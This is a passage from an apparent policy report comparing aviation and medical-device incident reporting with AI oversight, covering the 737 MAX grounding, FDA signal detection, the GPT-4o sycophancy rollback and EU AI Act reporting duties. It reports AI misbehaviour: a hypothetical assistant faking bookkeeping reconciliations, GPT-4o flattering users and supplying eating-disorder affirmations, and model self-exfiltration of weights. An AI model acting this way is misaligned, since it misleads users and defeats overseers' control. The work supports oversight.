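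The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash did more harm than its three-day wait for evidence after the second, though the wait drew much of the attention. In January 2024, the agency acted after a single incident, requiring inspections before 171 grounded 737-9 MAX aircraft could fly again (FAA, 2024).

The 2019 grounding lasted 20 months. More than 40 FAA engineers, pilots and other staff worked full-time on the review and identified seven safety issues. Under the revised software, MCAS does not act on a sensor reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilot still has enough control to raise the nose. The reviewers also found problems that had not caused either crash, including a rare computer failure that required the pilot to react quickly, and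 wires that ran too close together.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency approved the new design on 17 November 2020 and ended the grounding the next day. A second airworthiness directive then required owners to make the changes on each existing aircraft. Operators also had to test both sensors and make a check flight before an aircraft returned to service, and pilots at US airlines had to complete special training. FAA staff inspected each newly built aircraft instead of leaving that job to Boeing.

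Each country is responsible for the aircraft on its own register, so FAA orders do not apply worldwide. The FAA therefore urged other authorities to adopt its directive. The European Union's regulator, EASA, carried out its own design review and published it in January 2021 as the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

### The NTSB's recommendations

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations because the crashes happened there. The NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where the aircraft was designed and built, and used that role to examine how Boeing and the FAA had certified MCAS. It issued seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, while both investigations were still open.

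The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Boeing would have to account for all the alarms that a failure could set off, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as expected. The NTSB wanted the same for every other American airliner design, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators because manufacturers in their countries might have made similar assumptions.

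The remaining recommendations concerned future aircraft. The FAA should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its certification rules. It should also set standards for cockpit systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action when many alarms sound at once, and then require such systems.

These recommendations went beyond repairing MCAS, because Boeing's way of predicting human behaviour could have left faults in aircraft that had never crashed. Progress on them was slower than on the software. In 2023 a Department of Transportation review, described by AVweb, concluded that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on human factors.

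The investigations traced a crash to a shared design, and regulators had every aircraft corrected before it flew passengers again. But the FAA knew about the fault within about a week of the first crash, so neither missing reports nor a slow investigation caused the second. The FAA had the authority to ground the fleet and an estimate that predicted more deaths, but it trusted a temporary remedy. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Some were specific to one aircraft or airline, and a regulator inclined to see the crash as a one-off could find support in them.

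### Would the same remedy work for a trained model?

The fleet-wide fix depended on several features of civil aviation, and a trained AI model shares only some of them.

Investigators could compare MCAS against a specification. FAA rules even cover how heavy the control column must feel. A developer can publish rules for how its model should behave, and faking a bookkeeping reconciliation would plainly break them, but nobody writes a specification for what each part of a trained model should do. The MAX also shows the limits of specifications. An FAA draft review in February 2019 found that Boeing's work on MCAS had not broken the rules. The Transportation Department's Inspector General later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still misunderstood MCAS, according to HSToday.

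Engineers could also isolate MCAS, state exactly when it would activate, and rewrite those conditions. A model's tendency to cheat has no such clear boundary. *Breaking Bad* linked an internal pattern to cheating and found that damping the pattern made cheating less frequent but did not end it. A developer may have to retrain the model instead, which could change other behaviour and would require another full round of tests.

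An aircraft's approved configuration stays fixed until somebody authorises a change, so findings about one MAX applied to the rest. Generalising is easier for AI models in one respect, because copies of the same version are identical, whereas aircraft differ in wear and repairs. But the instructions, tools and memory around the model vary from product to product, and developers often replace one version with another. An investigator would need a record of the exact version and the instructions, tools and memory it had at the time of the incident.

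Authorities could also locate every MAX, because each was on a national register. At the time of the second crash, 59 airlines were flying 387 of them. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers knows who its direct customers are, but not necessarily what they have built with it. If the company has published the model for download, nobody has a complete list of the copies.

Finally, regulators could ground the aircraft. If an authority had the legal power to order it and was willing to do so, a developer could withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, far faster than airlines could modify a fleet. Downloaded copies are harder to withdraw. Even the worldwide grounding of the MAX relied on other countries' regulators, who knew which airlines to call, because US airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft.

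## How the FDA watches products after sale, and what its method would show about a chatbot update

Investigators could trace the MAX crashes to one piece of software because a crash is unmistakable and leaves wreckage and recordings. Harm from a medical device is often harder to recognize. When a patient on an infusion pump dies, the pump may have given too much of a drug, or the patient may have been too ill to survive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, therefore relies heavily on post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a product's safety after it goes on sale. Comparing many cases can reveal harms that no single case would. The same approach might suit a chatbot, since one bad answer is little evidence about the model as a whole.

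### Who must report, and how quickly

American rules require manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, to report certain problems with medical devices. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these deadlines, which run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event:

| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
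| Manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
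| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

To report a death or injury, the reporter needs only a reason to think that the device may have contributed. The manufacturer's duty to report malfunctions also covers many near misses. For example, when a pump's alarm fails while a nurse happens to be watching, the manufacturer must report the failure if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. But hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, and the rules for user facilities exclude doctors' offices, so the manufacturer may never learn of the failed alarm unless someone volunteers the information.

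The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page. For many years it published them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single system for all the products it regulates, and planned to add device reports by the end of May. In June, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* (Chen, 2026) described AEMS as the main public source for those reports. The new system makes the data faster to obtain and easier to search, but *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that companies' reporting duties have not changed.

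In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the database's reports to calculate rates of harm or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the reports do not show how often people use each device. A report also does not prove that the device caused the harm, and the rules let a company file one without admitting that the device was the cause.

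When the evidence suggests a device is faulty, the manufacturer usually recalls it, which means removing it from use or correcting it, for example with new software. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. It can also order a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale, which may provide information that scattered reports cannot. But in a 2016 commentary, FDA leaders wrote that such studies were often incomplete, inadequate and unenforced, according to Infection Control Today's *FDA Leaders Renew Call for National Device Evaluation System*.

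### Passive reports and active surveillance

This kind of reporting is passive, because the FDA waits for somebody to notice a problem, suspect the device and fill in a form. Active surveillance uses records kept for other reasons. The FDA's Sentinel System, which grew out of a 2007 law, searches insurance claims and health records that many organisations hold in a common format. In April 2024 its main database was still receiving new data on 128.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

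These records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so the FDA can calculate how often harm occurs. For example, a published report described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. Because one case could not show how common the problem was, the FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children taking beta-blockers developed low blood sugar. After also considering other evidence, it approved new warnings on the drugs' labels.

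Sentinel data also helped the FDA decide to end the special safety measures it had imposed on alosetron, a bowel drug that can cause ischaemic colitis (injury to the colon from poor blood flow). The data showed that the complication occurred at about the rate already given on the drug's label.

Sentinel mainly covers drugs. Congress required an active surveillance system for devices in 2012, but in July 2024 the FDA was still preparing to start with two devices, according to *Medical Devices* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The obstacles were a lack of funding and the fact that health records and insurance claims often omit a device's unique identifier. A record might show that a patient received a pacemaker but not which model, so an analyst could not connect any later harm to the right product.

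### How to find a signal in a pile of reports

Signal detection is a statistical search through many reports for a harm that occurs more often than expected. One of the simplest methods is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. They write about drugs, but the arithmetic is the same for devices. An analyst sorts every report by product and by type of harm. This table uses invented numbers for an imaginary infusion pump:

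| Invented numbers | Reports of overdose | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 12 (a) | 188 (b) | 200 (a + b) |
| All other pumps | 90 (c) | 5,910 (d) | 6,000 (c + d) |

The formula divides the overdose share of pump A's reports by the overdose share of the other pumps' reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Overdoses make up 12 of pump A's 200 reports, or 6%, and 90 of the other pumps' 6,000, or 1.5%, so the PRR is 4. Under a common rule, a result deserves attention if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the report counts differ from those expected if the pump and the type of harm were unrelated. For pump A's overdoses, it is about 21.5.

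A reader of one of the 12 reports might not be able to tell whether the pump failed or a nurse typed the wrong dose. But if overdoses made up the usual 1.5% of pump A's reports, there would be three, not 12. The extra nine justify taking some pumps apart, but they don't prove the pump is at fault. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the method as a first screen that produces false alarms, so experts still need to remove duplicates and read the individual reports.

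Under-reporting does not distort the PRR if it affects all kinds of report equally. If staff had filed only half of the reports about pump A, six out of 100 would concern overdoses and the PRR would still be 4. In practice, under-reporting is uneven. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about pump A and staff begin to report twice as many of its overdoses. Overdoses then make up 24 of 212 reports, and the PRR rises to 7.5 even though the pump is no more dangerous than before. If staff instead send in 800 extra complaints about a flickering screen, overdoses make up only 12 of 1,000 reports, so the PRR drops to 0.8 and the signal disappears.

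The PRR also doesn't measure how often pump A harms patients, because its formula divides by the number of reports, not the number of uses. If hospitals gave two million infusions with pump A and six million with the other pumps, pump A would have six overdose reports per million infusions and the others would have 15. If staff were equally likely to report an overdose with any pump, pump A would be the safer choice despite its PRR of 4. Overdoses are a large share of its reports only because it has few other problems.

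Comparing products with each other can also miss a fault they all share. If every pump contained the same defective chip, overdoses would make up a similar share of the reports about each pump, and every PRR would be close to 1. To find the fault, an analyst would have to compare pumps that have the chip with pumps that don't, such as older ones, which requires a record of which chip each pump contains. This problem is especially relevant to general-purpose AI. If most products in a market used one AI model, comparing them could miss a hazard in the model.

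### What the reports show about AI-enabled devices

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons in sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the system's first three years or so on the market, and it has received at least 100 since the change, according to OODA Loop's *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which carries an extract from a Reuters investigation. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the alleged injuries. Without the number of operations, it is hard to judge whether the change made the system less safe. If surgeons had performed about 12 times as many operations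 with TruDi after the change as before it, the rate of reports per operation would be roughly the same.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices after sale. They matched 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 with 943 reports in MAUDE. Two products, a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

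Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown points to a lower figure for AI, because the four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. Most of the devices had few reports or none. The manufacturers of the two products with the most reports may be more diligent about reporting, or more people may use their products, so the counts don't show that those two are dangerous or that the rest are safe.

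The reports also lacked basic information, and none gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These gaps are especially serious for AI, which may work well for the patients in one hospital and badly for those in another.

The categories can be misleading too. MAUDE listed two of the AI reports as deaths, but neither account attributed the death to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer reported an injury. It later found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. A remote monitoring platform would rank near the bottom by number of reports, with only two, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

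Some AI faults would be missing from incident reports even if everyone filed them perfectly. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily a malfunction, because the estimate left a 20% chance of this result. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong. A doctor who sees only one of these patients has no event to report.

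Performance can also drift over time as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Babic and colleagues point out that drift is not a reportable event under the FDA's rules. They suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on major changes to the training data or the conditions in which people use the device, and check whether the device treats similar patients alike.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries. They searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. Still, many recalls seem to have begun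 with other information, such as a company's own tests.

Devices without a clinical performance study had a recall rate of 7.8%, compared with 2.6% for those with one. The evidence for a link was much weaker after adjustment for other differences between the devices. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to rely on surveillance after sale to make up for limited testing before it.

### Monitoring and planned changes

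The FDA has acknowledged these gaps, but so far it has mostly asked for advice on how to fill them. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* describes draft guidance from January 2025, in which the FDA advised manufacturers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. In September 2025 the FDA published a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on how to detect drift. It noted that manufacturers test many AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA also said it was not proposing any new policy.

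In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and monitoring after sale was again one of the topics. Under the paper's approach, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments.

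In November 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, said it would help the FDA track how AI devices perform in hospitals. It was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but had no central way to follow their performance in use, as Yesil (2026) notes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*.

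The FDA has gone further on planned software changes, which are common. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received new software versions. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device must generally apply to the FDA again, but a predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists the plan's three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their impact.

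A later change that follows the plan needs no new application as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and another version in August 2025. But most manufacturers of AI devices were not using them from 2023 to 2025, according to a study described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

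### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

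OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

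OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of the experts who tried the new version before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the tests it did include gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the experts' concerns and released the update.

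Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI was also watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

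Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The account is unusually frank about a bad decision. But OpenAI was investigating itself, and outsiders did not have the test results or usage data needed to check its explanation.

### What it would take to catch such a change

ChatGPT was not a medical device, so none of the FDA's reporting duties applied. Even if they had, they would probably have produced few reports, because most sycophantic answers injure nobody, and a single one is rarely the kind of malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The deadlines would also have been too long. A deadline of five working days from the Sunday on which OpenAI recognised the problem would have fallen on Friday 2 May, several days after it withdrew the update.

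Complaints are an especially poor guide to sycophancy because many users enjoy it and may well give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. An analyst could have calculated a PRR by comparing complaints about the new version with complaints about the old one. This might have revealed the problem over the weekend, but only after the update had reached everyone. Publicity would also have inflated the PRR once examples had spread online.

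A better system would measure how often the model behaves badly, whether or not anyone complains. OpenAI would first have needed to define what to count. For example, reviewers could read a sample of conversations in which users ask for personal advice and count the answers that endorse a plan that is harmful under written guidelines. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but reviewers would also need examples to distinguish it from encouragement, and OpenAI would need to check that different reviewers judged the same answers the same way.

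It would also have needed a baseline, the rate for the previous version under the same guidelines. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers find harmful endorsements in 20 of 1,000 conversations with the old version and 50 of 1,000 with the new one. If the two versions were equally sycophantic, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 3,000 comparisons. A sample this small could therefore reveal the change before a general release.

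OpenAI's A/B test could have provided most of this. It compared the new version with the old one, and OpenAI knew how many people had tried the new one. But the test measured whether people liked the answers, partly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had also supplied the new reward signal, so OpenAI was judging the training by the same approval it had trained the model to win.

Which uses to count depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose one conversation in 50 asks for personal advice, and the outcome rises from 2% to 5% of those conversations. As a share of all conversations, it rises from 0.04% to 0.10%. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, reviewers would expect to find fewer than one case before the update and about one after it, so they would probably miss the change. OpenAI could select the relevant conversations from its own records, subject to users' privacy.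 A regulator would need OpenAI's cooperation or a legal right to the data.

Version labels would also be necessary, for the same reason that device surveillance needs unique identifiers. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name. A complaint dated 28 April might have been about the updated model with its original instructions, the updated model with the new system prompt, or the restored version. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the label would have to cover memory as well as the model and its instructions.

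Even with all this, OpenAI would know how often the model gave bad advice but not how many people it hurt, because mental health crises have many causes and were common before chatbots existed. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend health records over voluntary reports for harms that are already common, but these records do not normally show which chatbot a patient used, let alone which version.

Any such system also measures only what someone has defined. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, but the next unwanted change might be different. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something felt off, but they had no test to identify the problem. OpenAI promised that concerns like theirs could now block a release even when the measurements looked good.

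## The EU AI Act's two reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties, one for AI systems and one for the models inside them. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or for regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

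The Act calls the company that puts a system or model on the market its "provider", and an organisation that uses a system a "deployer". Suppose a software firm builds a tool for ranking emergency patients on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital. The hospital is the deployer, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the other company is the provider of the model. If the tool contributes to a patient's death, both providers may have to report it, to different authorities:

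| | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
| To whom | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, or the AI Office for some systems built on the provider's own model | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | "Without undue delay" |
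| Content | No list in the article; an incomplete first report is allowed | "Relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures |
| Follow-up | Provider investigates and corrects the system; authority acts within 7 days | No set procedure; the AI Office can use its general powers |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

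The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

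The provider then investigates its own system, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities, but they do not control the testing as the NTSB does. The provider only has to inform them before altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples. If ChatGPT had been a high-risk system, OpenAI might have had to notify an authority before it changed the system prompt to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it would not have had to wait for a reply.

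National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if they have taken no action. This gives the Commission a chance to notice the same fault in several countries.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised the resulting confusion. The Commission proposed clarifications in its draft guidance of September 2025.

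The Act does not define "incident". Under the draft, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The examples are broad, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, but an event is reportable only if harm follows.

The words "directly or indirectly" extend the duty to cases in which a person acts on the system's output. For instance, a doctor may harm a patient by choosing the wrong treatment after a system misreads a scan. The European Commission would treat the system's error as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

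The draft limits this to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. The exclusion could lead to disputes like the one over Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots. An AI provider that assumed users would catch its system's errors could call their failure to do so unexpected and decline to report the incident.

The first of the four harms is death or serious harm to a person's health. The Commission's examples, which are based on guidance for medical devices, include an illness that requires a hospital stay, a temporary loss of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that interferes with daily life. This category could cover the worsening of a user's eating disorder if somebody could show that a chatbot probably contributed to it.

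The second is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as a power or water network. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft counts a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it destroys equipment that is not readily available or records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. If an AI error blacked out a city for a day, but engineers restored the power and nothing was permanently lost, the incident might fall outside this category. A provider that cannot tell within two days whether the damage is irreversible should file an initial report.

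The third is an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. The Act does not use the word "serious" here, but the Commission proposed to limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, to avoid reports that required no action. The draft isn't entirely consistent with this limit, because it also uses one person's refused loan to illustrate indirect causation.

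The last category is serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the Commission considers whether the damage prevents the owner from using the item for its intended purpose, and says the cost should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. These tests suit a wrecked machine better than a stolen database or falsified accounts.

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. It published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, but had not issued a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers therefore had only a draft to guide them as the date Article 73 was due to apply approached.

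### Why the definition fits models badly

Article 55 requires model providers to report serious incidents, but the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Commission acknowledged the mismatch in its draft guidance and left the reporting duty for models to be covered in other documents.

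Read literally, the Act requires a model provider to report when a system containing its model does harm, but not when the provider finds something dangerous in the model itself. The difference is smaller for agents, because the European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that an AI agent typically counts as a system, since it has some form of interface. An agent's actions in a developer's own test could therefore be an incident involving a system. However, lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests, because it exempts some research.

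The larger problem is that the definition requires harm. It has no equivalent of the OECD's "AI hazard", and it is narrower than the FDA's rule for device manufacturers, which covers some malfunctions that hurt nobody.

In the bookkeeping example, an assistant fakes reconciliations because its underlying model tends to cheat. Bookkeeping is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not apply. The model's provider would have to report only if the faked accounts led to one of the four harms, and it is unclear whether a firm's financial loss counts as harm to property. The AI Office might therefore receive no incident report, even if thousands of products shared the tendency.

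The AI Office could still learn of the problem from the reports that developers following the EU's Code of Practice send it before releasing each model. These reports cover the model's risks, behaviour and evaluation results, and developers update them as the risks change. For a hazard that has not yet caused harm, such a report is probably more useful than either incident-reporting duty, but it can describe only hazards that the developer has looked for and found.

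### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 gives model providers no fixed deadlines and no list of what to report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies both in Commitment 9 of its chapter on safety and security. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
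|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must also report if it thinks its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps its records for at least five years.

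The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be long after the event. A developer may read about a death in the news without knowing that a product connected with the death used its model. To shorten this delay, the Code requires developers to check media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to help other companies and users report problems. This may not be enough, because most complaints go to the product's seller rather than the model's developer.

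The five-day category is the Code's most important addition. It covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The category also covers cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to a place outside the developer's control. Article 3(49) mentions none of these events, and the Code requires a report even if the breach has not yet led to any of the four harms in the Act. Of the reporting triggers in the two duties, this one comes closest to covering a hazard in the model itself.

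A full report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the developer has done or thinks the authorities should do. It also includes a root-cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, such as the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer can complete this analysis after the first report.

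The model's developer carries out the analysis, and it is more likely to look for causes in the model than a firm that only built a product on it would be. But the developer could describe the outputs, the inputs and the failed safeguard without explaining why training had produced the behaviour. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash similarly did not explain the software's misclassification.

The Code mentions near misses in two places, but neither requires a developer to report a near miss by itself. A report on a serious incident must include related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), some near misses should also prompt a developer to review its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. The AI Office would therefore normally receive data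 on near misses only after a related incident had done harm or breached security.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker protection than the American statute that keeps NTSB accident reports out of damages suits, because a claimant may still try to use a report in court even if it admits nothing.

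### Developers that have not signed

By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Meta declined to sign.

A developer that does not sign the code still has the duty in Article 55, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has complied.

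The main practical difference is that developers who have not signed the Code could argue that "without undue delay" allows more than five days, or that a theft of weights that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident. The Commission has separate guidelines on how it applies the term "serious incident" to models, and it could use the Code as evidence of what counts as prompt reporting. But neither document can change the Act's definition, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say on its interpretation.

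### Overlap with other reporting rules

Many high-risk systems already come under other EU reporting rules, and Article 73 requires less reporting where several of those rules apply. Providers of AI medical devices report deaths and injuries under the device rules, and only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If a scanner missed a tumour and the patient died, the manufacturer would report the death as a device incident. It might also have to report under the AI Act if the scanner systematically missed tumours in patients of one ethnic group.

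A similar limit applies to providers of systems for the Act's listed uses if other EU laws impose equivalent reporting duties on them. In the Commission's draft, this includes systems for power, water and road traffic, and some in finance. For example, a provider of software that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage would report an ordinary failure to the authorities for infrastructure or cybersecurity, but would also report under the AI Act if the software systematically cut off low-income areas. The EU's main cybersecurity directive for essential services sets a faster timetable than the AI Act, with a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

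Since 11 September 2026, a further set of rules has required manufacturers of products with digital components to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73 because they have their own safety laws, so a European equivalent of the Tempe crash or the MCAS failures would not trigger it. In July 2026 legislators moved machinery into this group. The Commission must add matching requirements, including one on incident reporting, to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

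These exceptions spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but they also split the evidence between authorities. Suppose one general-purpose model contributes to a missed diagnosis, a failure in a water network and an industrial accident. Three authorities could receive reports under three laws, and perhaps none would know that the products used the same model. The exceptions do not apply to Article 55, so the model's provider would have to report any serious incident in any sector. The AI Office could then connect the cases, if the provider had learned of them.

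### Which duties apply now

The AI Act has been taking effect in stages since 2025. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some stages but left others alone:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, for models first marketed in the EU since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including fines | 2 August 2026 |
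| Article 55, for older models | 2 August 2027 |
| Main rules on high-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
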